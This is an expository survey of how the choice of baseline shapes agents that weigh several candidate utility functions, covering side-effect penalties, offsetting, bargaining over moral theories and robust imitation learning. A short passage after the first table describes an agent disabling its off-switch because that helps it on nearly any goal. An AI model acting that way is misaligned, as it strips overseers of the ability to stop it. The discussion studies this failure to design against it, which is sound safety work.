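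The never-acted baseline had a different fault. In a second puzzle, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so rescuing it creates a lasting difference from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. A maximin agent that works with gains would offset only if some candidate utility function scored lower with the vase intact, because a difference from the baseline counts against an outcome only when it is a loss.

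Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Their method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. They tested it with 30 randomly generated reward functions as the auxiliary goals. Every version below passed two further tests, which involved a crate and a pacing human.

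| Version | Leaves a moving pallet alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't disable its off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | No | Yes | No |
| Never acted | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row concerns status-quo normalisation directly. An agent that disables its off-switch can still pursue almost any goal, so it does better on nearly all of them than it would if it were shut down. A penalty on losses doesn't discourage this, and neither does Taylor's rule, unless some candidate utility function assigns value to people being able to switch the agent off.

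Turner and colleagues also point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about why the default deserves respect. Comparing with the present state assumes that the world is already well arranged for the correct objective. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted assumes that the processes under way at the start are well arranged for it. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging things in response to the agent, so the latest default is the one to respect.

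That last assumption fails in an example from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise agent can simulate the future before it acts, so it predicts the broken vase and is penalized for opening the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent leaves the door open and goes to the store.

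The stepwise baseline performed best overall in the 2018 paper, but because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues later recommended comparing with inaction from the start, and accepted that this makes offsetting possible again. They argue that some offsetting is good, such as closing the door, which undoes an effect that was not part of the task. Putting the vase back on the belt undoes the task itself, and to prevent this they suggest rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact, not just for picking it up.

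These experiments show which motives each baseline creates in an agent that can calculate it. They give little evidence about whether an agent could calculate the baseline outside a puzzle. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models of the environment, and Krakovna and colleagues used one in 2018 to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing.

### An agent that considers other people's values

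*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes something closer to an ensemble agent. The agent does its task first, and then people or other machines act from the resulting state. It has a finite set of functions V, with a probability for each. Each function estimates how well someone could do from a given state. The functions can belong to different people or be alternative guesses about one person.

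One version of the agent maximises its own reward plus the lowest V at the final state. This is the maximin rule on raw scores, so the choice depends on where each function's zero happens to be. Another version adds

Σ P(V) · min(V(final state), V(initial state)).

The agent loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than at the start, but earns nothing for leaving them better off. If we give v1 and v2 equal probability and apply this rule to the earlier options, A scores the same as doing nothing, C scores 2 points less, and B scores 3 less. Taylor's agent would choose A.

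Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe their baseline as the initial state, but V(initial state) estimates what others would go on to achieve from there if the agent stopped at once. In their simplest setting, nothing else happens while the agent works, so this is the same as the shutdown baseline. If the sushi were moving during the task, V(initial state) and the shutdown baseline would differ again.

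### When doing nothing is disastrous or uncertain

For some agents, doing nothing is one of the worst available options. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which crashes if it does nothing. Relative to that default, spilling coffee in the car does not count as harm. Every candidate utility function would assign zero to the crash, so a maximin agent would count almost any way of staying on the road as an improvement. The guarantee would still hold, but it would protect very little. A better default would be to follow the road, though Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task.

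Uncertainty about the default raises another problem. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where, 10% of the time, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. Status-quo normalisation subtracts an average over all the cases, so the agent can offset a loss in some with a gain in others. If the vase is worth 10, its expected value at the status quo is 9. An agent that always stops the person can break the vase in one ninth of the remaining cases and still score zero.

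Krakovna and colleagues would compare the agent's effects with what was going to happen in each case, given the same chance events. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation. The trade is harmless to a designer who cares only about expected value, because the vase survives as often as before, but it matters to one who wants to hold the agent responsible for the damage it does.

### Moving the zero after each step

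Suppose the agent has already achieved gains of 5 on v1 and 1 on v2, written (5, 1), and can now move to (2, 2). If the zero stays at the original status quo, the maximin agent moves, because its smallest gain rises from 1 to 2. If the zero has been reset to (5, 1), the same move is a loss of 3 on v1 and a gain of 1 on v2, so the agent refuses.

With a moving zero, the order of the offers can decide the result. An agent offered (5, 1) and then (1, 5) accepts the first and rejects the second, because swapping would lower v1 by 4. If the offers arrive in the opposite order, it ends up at (1, 5). So whoever sets the order decides which candidate does well. An agent that sees both offers together, and can commit to a fair coin toss between them, expects (3, 3). But once it has accepted (5, 1), it rejects the toss, because the toss would lower v1 by 2 in expectation.

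A moving zero protects gains because no later choice may lower any candidate's expected value below the level it has reached. This is useful if people have come to rely on an improvement. A moving zero also blocks circular trades, as Bewley's inertia does. With a fixed zero, an agent using only the sign test could keep paying to swap (5, 1) for (1, 5) and back until one candidate reached zero. A maximin agent would refuse the first swap because the fee would lower its smallest gain.

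Moving the zero makes the agent keep the gains it has made and ignore the harm it has done. Suppose the agent tosses its weighted coin between B and C, lands on B, and is now at (30, −6). It then chooses between B and C again. With a fixed zero, it gives C a probability of 80%, which brings the expected total on each candidate to 32.8. With a moved zero, it ignores the loss on v2 and gives B a 60% chance again.

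In Bewley's first version of inertia, each accepted plan becomes the new status quo. This suits a person who can decide for himself when to write off a loss, but a designer who wants to hold an agent to account has more reason to keep the zero fixed.

### Committees in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth described agents of this kind in his post *Why Subagents?*. An agent might refuse to trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, and also refuse the reverse trade. No utility function over toppings describes this behaviour, but it can be described as a committee whose members each have their own utility function, where the agent makes a change only if no member objects. Wentworth argued that nothing was wrong with such an agent, since nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades. The veto amounts to resetting every member's zero after each change, because members compare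 each proposal with what the agent has now.

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth wrote that someone he calls Nate had convinced him he was wrong. An agent with gaps in its preferences follows a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another available plan. The members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

For example, suppose the agent will get one of two offers, with equal chances. One raises v1 by 10 and lowers v2 by 1, and the other does the same with v1 and v2 swapped. The committee vetoes whichever offer arrives, so both members stay at 0. If they had agreed beforehand to accept either offer, each would have had an expected gain of 4.5. Taylor's agent accepts this agreement because it compares whole policies with a single fixed zero. If it makes a new plan after the offer arrives, it behaves like the committee.

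One critic of the retraction answered that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose so that no other sequence of actions would predictably have been better by its own preferences. He asked for an example of a commitment such an agent would want to make. An agent that picks a plan no other plan beats, and then follows it, meets his description and has nothing to gain from further commitments. The committee in the example doesn't meet that description. The exchange therefore counts against a veto at every step, but leaves open whether preferences may have gaps. Another critic noted that gaps can come from missing information or limited computing power, even without a committee.

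A commenter on Wentworth's first post asked what the agent does when it has no pizza and must choose between mushroom and pepperoni, and how close the agent has to be to the mushroom pizza to count as having it. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't settle the choice, which depends on the agent's internal structure. A designer who uses a moving zero has to give the agent a rule for when an offer becomes the new status quo.

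### The objection that the baseline protects existing advantage

The status quo may be a poor standard of fairness, whichever future it refers to. Amartya Sen raised this objection to the Nash bargaining solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Workers who face unemployment may accept very low wages because they would otherwise starve. Bargaining theory may predict this deal correctly, but that doesn't make the deal good.

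Suppose workers and an employer can divide 100 units of value. If neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives 50 to each. If the employer would get 60 without a deal, only 40 units are left to gain, and the solution gives the workers 20 and the employer 80. A maximin agent that compares gains chooses the same division. If it compared total amounts instead, it would try to give each side 50.

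Applied to status-quo normalisation, the objection runs as follows:

1. The status quo is far better by some candidates' standards than by others'.
2. Nobody has shown that this difference is justified.
3. Setting every candidate to zero at the status quo removes the difference from the agent's scores.
4. An agent that refuses every loss from zero will never reduce an advantage to relieve a disadvantage, however large the benefit.
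5. The agent therefore protects an advantage that nobody has justified.

Step 1 appears to compare levels across utility functions, which the preferences they represent don't support on their own. It can be restated within each function. For example, the status quo might achieve 95% of the distance from the worst to the best feasible outcome on v1, but only 5% on v2. Step 4 holds for the maximin rule, and for a rule that discards options with losses and then multiplies the gains. It doesn't hold for a weighted sum with fixed weights, because the choice of zero doesn't affect how the sum ranks options.

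The objection is most natural if the candidates stand for people, since people can have claims against each other. If the candidates are guesses about one right function, a wrong guess has no claim to a fair share, but it can still block a good reform. Suppose v1 counts only the benefits of cheap meat to people, and v2 also counts the suffering of farm animals. A reform that lowers v1 by 1 and raises v2 by 1,000 fails the sign test. If v2 is right, the agent has refused to relieve enormous suffering in order to avoid a small loss on a mistaken candidate. In general, refusing all losses does the most harm when the status quo scores very badly on the right candidate.

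### The defence that it limits harm

The main defence of the baseline starts from disagreement:

1. Nobody can justify to everyone a rate for trading a loss on one candidate against a gain on another.
2. An agent that makes such trades uses some rate anyway, and so imposes it on people who reject it.
3. An agent that avoids all losses makes no such trades, and it doesn't cause the bad things that would have happened without it.
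4. People can still change the status quo by their own means.
5. The agent therefore limits the harm it could do in the service of the wrong values.

Krakovna and colleagues rely on part of step 3 in their 2020 paper. They hold that a default course of action can have bad outcomes, but that those outcomes don't count as the agent's side effects because the agent doesn't cause them. Not everyone accepts that letting harm happen is so different from causing it, and the distinction is harder to defend when the agent could easily prevent the harm. The agent also needs some rate of exchange to choose among improvements, such as gains of (4, 3) and (1, 20), even though neither option involves a loss.

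Whether step 4 holds depends on what "the status quo" means. Suppose a legislature has passed a law that will soon lower v1 by 10 and raise v2 by 10. Under the present-state baseline, the law would push v1 below zero, so a maximin agent has a reason to stop it. Under the shutdown baseline, the zero already includes the law's effects, so stopping the law would push v2 below zero. The objection that the agent protects existing advantages is therefore strongest against the present-state baseline, since under the shutdown baseline the agent protects only the advantages that would have survived without the agent.

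Step 4 also becomes weaker as people hand over more decisions. People can still make every hard tradeoff themselves if the agent only writes one report a week. But if it runs a country's budget, a rule against all losses prevents it from doing most redistribution, and few people are left to do it instead.

### Choosing a disagreement point for moral theories

Bargaining theorists face the same choice when they pick a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a bargain inside one person's head. Their version of the Nash solution raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory, then multiplies the results.

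In a bargain between people, the disagreement point is a matter of fact. Theories don't really bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They propose to pick whichever point makes the whole approach give sensible answers, and consider several:

- The anti-utopia point, which gives each theory the lowest score it gets from any available option.
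- The random dictator point, where the person draws a theory at random, with chances equal to her credences, and does what it ranks highest.
- A point fixed from outside the set of options, such as doing nothing or doing what is best apart from morality.

An option is a contender only if every theory rates it at least as good as the disagreement point. The disagreement point also affects how strongly each theory can bargain, because a theory with little to gain from agreement is in a strong position.

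For example, if B and C are the only options and the agent can use lotteries, it chooses B with the following probabilities.

| Disagreement point | Equal credence in v1 and v2 | 90% credence in v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | 50% | 90% |
| Random dictator | 50% | 90% |
| Status quo | 50.5% | 81.5% |
| Option E | 38.5% | 83.4% |

The first row follows from a result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. When two theories disagree about two options, bargaining from the anti-utopia point gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory. For other disagreement points, the solution is as close as the available options allow to a similar proportional lottery, rescaled to the range where the result is no worse than the disagreement point on either theory.

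The same result applies to charitable giving. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* describes the intuitive appeal of dividing a budget between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them, and reports that some philanthropists already do something like this. Bargaining from the anti-utopia point supports that division if each theory's value rises linearly with spending.

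Bargaining from the status quo may not split a budget in proportion to a donor's credences. Suppose she divides her credence between two theories with different favourite charities. By each theory's standard, giving the whole budget to its favourite is worth 10, giving it all to the other charity is worth 4, and giving nothing is worth 0. If she has 90% credence in one theory, bargaining from the anti-utopia point, where both theories score 4, splits the budget 90 to 10. Bargaining from the status quo gives everything to that theory's favourite, as it would at any credence above about 71%. The other theory's gain is already 4 when that charity gets everything, so a split would add proportionally less to it.

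### Fanaticism and irrelevant options

The disagreement point also determines how much influence an improbable theory can have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. Philosophers call this fanatical, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected value across theories. They show that bargaining can still lead to it if the disagreement point is far worse than the anti-utopia point by the probable theory's standard but only slightly worse by the improbable theory's.

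Suppose the agent has 1% credence in v2. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the agent gives C, the best option on v2, a 1% chance. If we keep the disagreement point at −6 on v2 and lower it on v1, C's chance rises, because the agent will give up more on v1 to avoid a worse disagreement outcome. Below −3,370 on v1, the agent picks C for certain.

If the status quo is the disagreement point, C must have a chance of at least 10.7%, however small the credence in v2, because any lottery that gives C a smaller chance would be an expected loss on v2. A designer who likes the status quo for its caution has to accept this danger or remove improbable candidates before the agent starts.

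The status quo does better when someone adds a bad option to the list. In another of their examples, a grant-maker with four applications divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
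| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is worse than cash transfers on both theories, so it shouldn't affect the choice among the others. But it lowers the worst available score on the first theory from 10 to −50. With equal credences, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point is to eradicate the disease if there is no rat application and to make cash transfers if there is one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from options that no other option dominates, which removes the problem in this case. If the disagreement point is instead making no grant, worth 0 on both theories, eradicating the disease wins either way, because the status quo doesn't depend on who else applies.

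### Problems that no disagreement point removes

Some results don't depend on the disagreement point. The Nash product uses only each theory's expected gain, so a donor who wants to split her budget should be equally happy to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to whichever cause it picks. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would accept the coin, and they count this against bargaining.

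They also object that the answer changes with how one divides up decisions. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people.

| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
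| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately from its own anti-utopia point, she tosses a fair coon for each, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over the two together, she lets two die, reduces extinction risk, and scores 9 on both theories. Bargaining over them together lets her follow each theory on the choice that matters more by that theory's standard, which she can't do if the choices come up one at a time. The committee that vetoed both offers also made the mistake of considering its choices separately. An agent that compares a whole policy with one fixed zero avoids this mistake only if the policy covers both decisions.

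In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value across theories. In the published version (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

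## Other baselines: a demonstrator, the best attainable result, an average

A maximin agent doesn't have to measure gains from inaction. It can also measure them from what a human expert achieved, from the best result it could have obtained, or from an average over its options. All of these rules fit one formula. If v_i(π) is the expected value of policy π on candidate i, the agent follows the π that achieves

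max over π of min over i of [v_i(π) − b_i].

Only the baselines b_i differ from rule to rule.

| Baseline | b_i | Lowest score the agent can secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Could be anything |
| Status quo | v_i if the agent does nothing | At least 0 |
| Demonstrator | v_i of what the demonstrator did | At least 0, if the agent can do the same |
| Best attainable | The highest v_i of any policy | At most 0 |
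| Average | The mean v_i over the options | At least 0, if the agent can choose at random |

The zeros in the last column come from the argument behind Taylor's guarantee. If some available policy scores exactly b_i on every candidate, the agent's choice does at least as well as that policy. With the best attainable result as the baseline, the agent reaches 0 only if a single policy is best for every candidate.

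Except in the first row, the subtraction cancels the designer's original choice of zeros, as it does for the status quo. All five rules still depend on units.

Raising every b_i by the same amount lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change which option is chosen. With two candidates, only the difference b1 − b2 matters. In the four-option example without lotteries, the choice again switches from C to A at 83 and from A to B at 100.

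| Baseline | b1 | b2 | b1 − b2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | C |
| Status quo (Q) | 100 | 10 | 90 | A |
| A demonstrator who chose B | 130 | 4 | 126 | B |
| Best attainable | 130 | 60 | 70 | C |
| Average of the four options | 107.5 | 21.75 | 85.75 | A |

The agent copies the demonstrator here because no other option beats B under both candidate utility functions. If the demonstrator had chosen C, the agent would have chosen C too.

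### Two routes

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) give an example in which the demonstrator's baseline reverses the choice. An agent can take a top or bottom route, and either of two reward functions, w1 and w2, may be right. The demonstrator took the top route, which scores 100 on w1 and 70 on w2. The bottom route scores 90 on both.

| Baseline | Top route, lowest score | Bottom route, lowest score | Choice |
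|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 90 | Bottom |
| Expert (100, 70) | 0 | −10 | Top |
| Best attainable (100, 90) | −20 | −10 | Bottom |
| Average (95, 80) | −10 | −5 | Bottom |

The bottom route scores −10 on w1 and +20 on w2 relative to the expert, and the loss on w1 rules it out. It falls short of the best attainable result by at most 10, while the top route can fall short by 20. The example doesn't include a status quo. An agent that used standing still as its baseline would take the bottom route if standing still were worth the same on both functions, and the top route if it were worth over 20 points more on w1 than on w2.

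Huang and colleagues favour the unadjusted rule because the bottom route guarantees 90 and the top route only 70. This compares a w2 score with a w1 score, so it assumes that the two functions share a meaningful zero. Adding 30 to every w2 score doesn't change w2's preferences, but the top route then scores (100, 100) and the bottom route (90, 120), so the unadjusted rule picks the top. In their model each function is a weighted sum of features of the world, so a route with none of the features scores zero. Whether that is a sensible common zero depends on how someone chose to encode the features.

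Using the expert as the baseline requires weaker assumptions about the scores. The bottom route does worse than the expert on w1 in any units, so the top route wins however the zeros and scales are set. But we still have to assume that the expert's 10-point advantage on w1 should be kept even when giving it up would gain 20 points on w2.

Choosing by regret requires a common unit for the two functions. If we triple every w1 score, the bottom route falls short by 30 on w1, and the agent takes the top route instead. In the original units, an agent that can randomize would take the top route a third of the time, which limits its expected regret to about 6.7 on either function.

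Huang and colleagues use the expert as evidence about which reward functions are possible, rather than as a baseline. They assume that the expert came within 25 points of the best available score on the right function, which rules out neither w1 nor w2. If we instead assumed that the expert came within 5 points, and that the right function could also be a weighted average of w1 and w2, then w2 could have at most half the weight. The top route's worst score would rise to 85, and the bottom route's advantage would shrink from 20 points to 5. If the expert were perfect, the advantage would vanish. Using the demonstrator as a baseline as well therefore matters less when the agent trusts the demonstrator more as evidence.

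### Doing at least as well as an expert

Apprenticeship learning means learning to act by watching an expert whose reward function is unknown. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a method that matches the expert's behaviour on a list of features, such as speed and collisions for a driver. An apprentice that matches every feature scores about the same as the expert on any weighted sum of those features, including sums on which the expert does badly.

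Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wanted an apprentice that could do better. They assume that the right reward function is a weighted sum of k known features, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. Their apprentice chooses the policy that maximises

min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E],

where μ(π) lists the policy's expected total of each feature over time, with later amounts discounted, and μ_E is the same list for the expert. The minimum always occurs where all the weight is on one feature, so the apprentice is maximising its smallest gain over the expert on any feature. Each feature acts as a candidate utility function whose zero is the expert's score.

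Syed and Schapire treat this as a game against an opponent who chooses the weights. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game doesn't depend on who commits first, provided the players can randomise. If the opponent commits first, the apprentice can choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. So the smallest gain, v*, is at least zero.

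There are far too many policies to list, so the algorithm finds a good mixture in rounds:

1. Start with equal weight on every feature.
2. Find the best policy for the current weighted sum.
3. Compare that policy with the expert on each feature, and cut the weights most where the policy did best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then draw one of the policies at random and follow it throughout.

The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k · ln k in the guarantee for Abbeel and Ng's method. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the result is very likely to score at least the expert's value plus v*, minus a small error.

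To beat the expert, the apprentice has to know whether each feature is good or bad, for example that speed is good and collisions are bad. If the designer isn't sure, she can include both a feature and its negation. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* drops to zero and the apprentice imitates the expert. The same pair leaves an agent doing nothing under status-quo normalisation.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a simulator of a car driving through traffic on a three-lane highway. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The table gives the speed, then the collisions and off-road events per second.

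| Expert | Expert's driving | Abbeel and Ng's method | Syed and Schapire's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast, 1.1, 0 | Fast, 1.1, 0 | Fast, 0.5, 0 |
| Bad | Slow, 2.23, 8.0 | Slow, 2.23, 8.0 | Medium, 0, 0 |

The apprentice drove more safely after watching the bad expert than after watching the fast one. The fast expert already drove at top speed, so slowing down would have counted as a loss on the speed feature, and the apprentice avoided only the collisions it could avoid at that speed. The bad expert left room to improve on all three features. A demonstrator baseline preserves any behavior the demonstrator took to an extreme, even if nobody would endorse it.

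When no expert is available, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero, which turns the method into the unadjusted rule. In the simulator, this version drove at medium speed without collisions. This good result is partly due to the encoding. The speed feature ranges from 1/2 to 1, while the two safety features are 1/2 when the car is driving safely and 0 otherwise. The speed feature is therefore never lower than the safety features, so the agent puts safety first. If the designers had encoded the three speeds as 0, 1/4 and 1/2, the agent would have had a reason to accept some collisions to drive faster.

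The demonstrator's score is an estimate, and its error carries over into the guarantee. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, halving the error takes about four times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a related method that subtracts the demonstrator's score in the same way but adds a bonus for random behaviour. It proves that twice as many demonstrations are enough to halve one measure of the mismatch between the learned behaviour and the demonstrator's. This result concerns how well the agent imitates the demonstrator, not how far it can improve on the demonstrator.

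### The worst 5% of reward functions

A pure maximin agent gives full attention to the worst candidate, however improbable. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, soften this with probabilities. Their agent infers from demonstrations how likely each reward function is, then maximises

λ · (average of ψ) + (1 − λ) · (average of ψ over the worst 5% of reward functions).

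Here ψ is the policy's score under a given reward function, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight on the average. The 5% is adjustable. The score is either the policy's expected return or that return minus the demonstrator's. Brown and colleagues call the second version baseline regret, although it measures a gain over the demonstrator, whose own return may be far below the best attainable.

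The baseline doesn't affect the first term, for the same reason that it doesn't affect a weighted sum. It affects the second term because it changes which reward functions count as the worst 5%.

Suppose an agent can cross a grid by a detour over six white cells or a shortcut over two white cells and one red cell. A demonstrator took the detour. One reward function gives −1 for each white cell and −10 for each red cell. The other gives −10 for each white cell and −12 for each red cell.

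| Route | White 1, red 10 | White 10, red 12 | Lowest return | Lowest gain over demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −12 | −32 | −32 | −6 |
| Detour | −6 | −60 | −60 | 0 |

On raw returns, both routes do worst under the second function, and the agent takes the shortcut because it is shorter. But the second function gives the demonstration the same low return as the detour, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes that loss. The worst case is then that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the agent takes the detour.

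Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid with red and white cells of unknown cost. The demonstrator visited only white cells, but the agent also had to act in a corner the demonstration didn't cover. They sampled 2,000 reward functions consistent with the demonstration. With λ at 0, the version without a baseline took a shortcut through a red cell, while the version with a baseline avoided red cells completely. As λ rose, the version with a baseline became more likely to take the shortcut, and at λ = 1 the two versions were identical.

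Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that plans for the worst case and one that ignores risk. Brown and colleagues measured this across the 2,000 reward functions, without declaring one of them correct. The comparison therefore shows that each version does what it was built to do on a grid designed to bring out the difference, but not whether avoiding red was right.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to environments whose dynamics the agent has to learn by trial. The paper derives the learning rule with and without a demonstrator baseline, but its experiments use expected return, so they test caution about reward functions without that baseline. In one task, a simulated robot learned how to collect rubbish using three ambiguous comparisons between demonstrations.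 It collected 8.4 pieces per episode, against 3.4 for the best of five other methods, and spent 0.1 steps in a forbidden region, against 1.2 for the next best. In the Atari game Boxing, the method scored 23.9, while none of the others scored above 1.7.

Javed and colleagues report results with the best λ for these two tasks, which makes the method look better. The Boxing result comes from only three training runs. Learning also became unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the agent with λ = 0 did worse than the agent with λ = 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

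### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares several baselines directly. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She tests it on dirt and grass and forgets that the robot might meet lava. The robot treats her function as evidence about what she wants rather than taking it literally. Many reward functions would have produced the same good behaviour on dirt and grass, but they assign different rewards to lava. The robot samples a set of these functions and plans for the worst case among them.

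Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix why this plan isn't well defined yet. Each sampled function gives a trajectory ξ the reward w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features and w is a list of weights. If someone re-encodes the features by adding a constant list φ0, every trajectory's reward under w rises by w · φ0. Because this amount depends on w, the re-encoding moves the sampled functions' zeros relative to each other. That can change a worst-case plan, though not one that maximises average reward. They also prove that shifting the features in the training environment doesn't change the robot's inference about Alice's intentions, so the arbitrary zero causes trouble only at the planning stage.

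Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions, a1 and a2. If we subtract a2's features from both, a2 scores 0 under every sampled function, and the robot picks a2 unless a1 is better under all of them. If we subtract a1's features instead, the robot picks a1 unless a2 is better under all of them. Options B and C from the earlier example behave the same way, since each wins when it is set to zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because the zeros of a feature encoding are usually arbitrary. They conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point, and they try three.

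When the initial state is the baseline, the robot's starting position scores zero under every sampled function. If the functions disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay there.

*Training feature counts.* The zero is the average list of features that the robot would have produced by following Alice's function in the training environment. When in doubt, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have seen there. This is a demonstrator baseline in which the demonstrator is the robot itself, following the function Alice wrote. (A reference policy plays a similar part in training language models.)

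*Other trajectories.* The baseline for each sampled function is

c = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ,

where the integral runs over all trajectories. A trajectory's score, w · φ(ξ) − c, is then the logarithm of its probability for an agent that chooses at random but favours trajectories with high reward under w. A trajectory scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every function.

The last baseline lies between an average and a best attainable result, and the designer's choice of unit determines which of the two it resembles. With a finite list of options, the integral becomes a sum. When rewards differ by many units, the best option dominates the sum, and c is nearly the highest reward. When they differ by a small fraction of a unit, c is nearly the average reward plus a constant that is the same for every function. For the two routes in their original units, the baselines on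 w1 and w2 differ by 10, as they do for the best attainable result. If we divide every score by 100, they differ by the equivalent of 14.6 original points, close to the 15 for the average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the three baselines in a grid world to pick a planning method before their main experiment. Training feature counts did best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. A test map was 5% lava and otherwise had the same mix of dirt and grass, so the robot could usually find a route similar to those in training. They expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. For example, in a test environment with no familiar route to the target, the robot would have nothing suitable to imitate.

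Whether the robot finds one worst function for a whole trajectory or a separate one for each step mattered even more than the baseline. The per-step version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust. For each type of terrain, it needs at least one sampled function to be right about the danger, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled function to be right about every type at once. Huang and colleagues suggest that the per-step version may be too pessimistic, and their method applies one reward function throughout.

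### Inertia as a fault and as an aim

The robot that picks a2 unless a1 is better under every function follows the rule that Bewley calls inertia, and Taylor's guarantee depends on the same refusal to accept losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object to this rule in the two-action example, yet they call it desirable that a robot at its initial-state baseline stays put when it is very uncertain. These judgements are compatible because whether inertia is desirable depends on which outcome is set to zero. If a2 means standing still, the robot is being cautious by staying there. If a2 means driving onto the lava, the robot drives onto the lava unless every sampled function prefers the alternative.

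Even a sensible default can make the agent too reluctant to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) gives a case where the reluctance persists even when almost everyone prefers the change. A planner knows how well off each person is under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. She also knows who would prefer a proposed policy, but not by how much. Suppose everyone is at 0.5 now and 90% prefer the proposal. In the worst case, those 90% gain almost nothing and the other 10% fall to 0, for an average of 0.45. In the best case, the 90% rise to 1 and the rest lose almost nothing, for an average of 0.95. A maximin planner keeps the current policy because 0.45 is less than 0.5,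 and she would also keep it if 99% preferred the proposal.

A planner who minimises her maximum regret switches, because her regret could be as high as 0.45 if she keeps the current policy but at most 0.05 if she adopts the proposal. In general, she adopts the proposal when the share of people who prefer it is larger than the average welfare under the current policy, so her decision depends on the vote, unlike the maximin planner's.

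### Falling short of the best attainable result

A policy's regret under a utility function is the best attainable score minus the policy's score. Minimising the largest regret is therefore the common formula with b_i set to the best attainable score. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) uses the same definition of regret for an agent unsure about its reward function, the effects of its actions and where it will start.

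Minimax regret and maximin are easy to confuse, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they lead to the same choice only in special cases. It follows from the formula that they agree when the best attainable score is the same on every candidate, because all the baselines are then equal. Otherwise, a candidate on which every option scores badly can determine maximin's choice, even if the agent can do little to improve that score. Minimax regret discounts that candidate because the best attainable score on it is also low.

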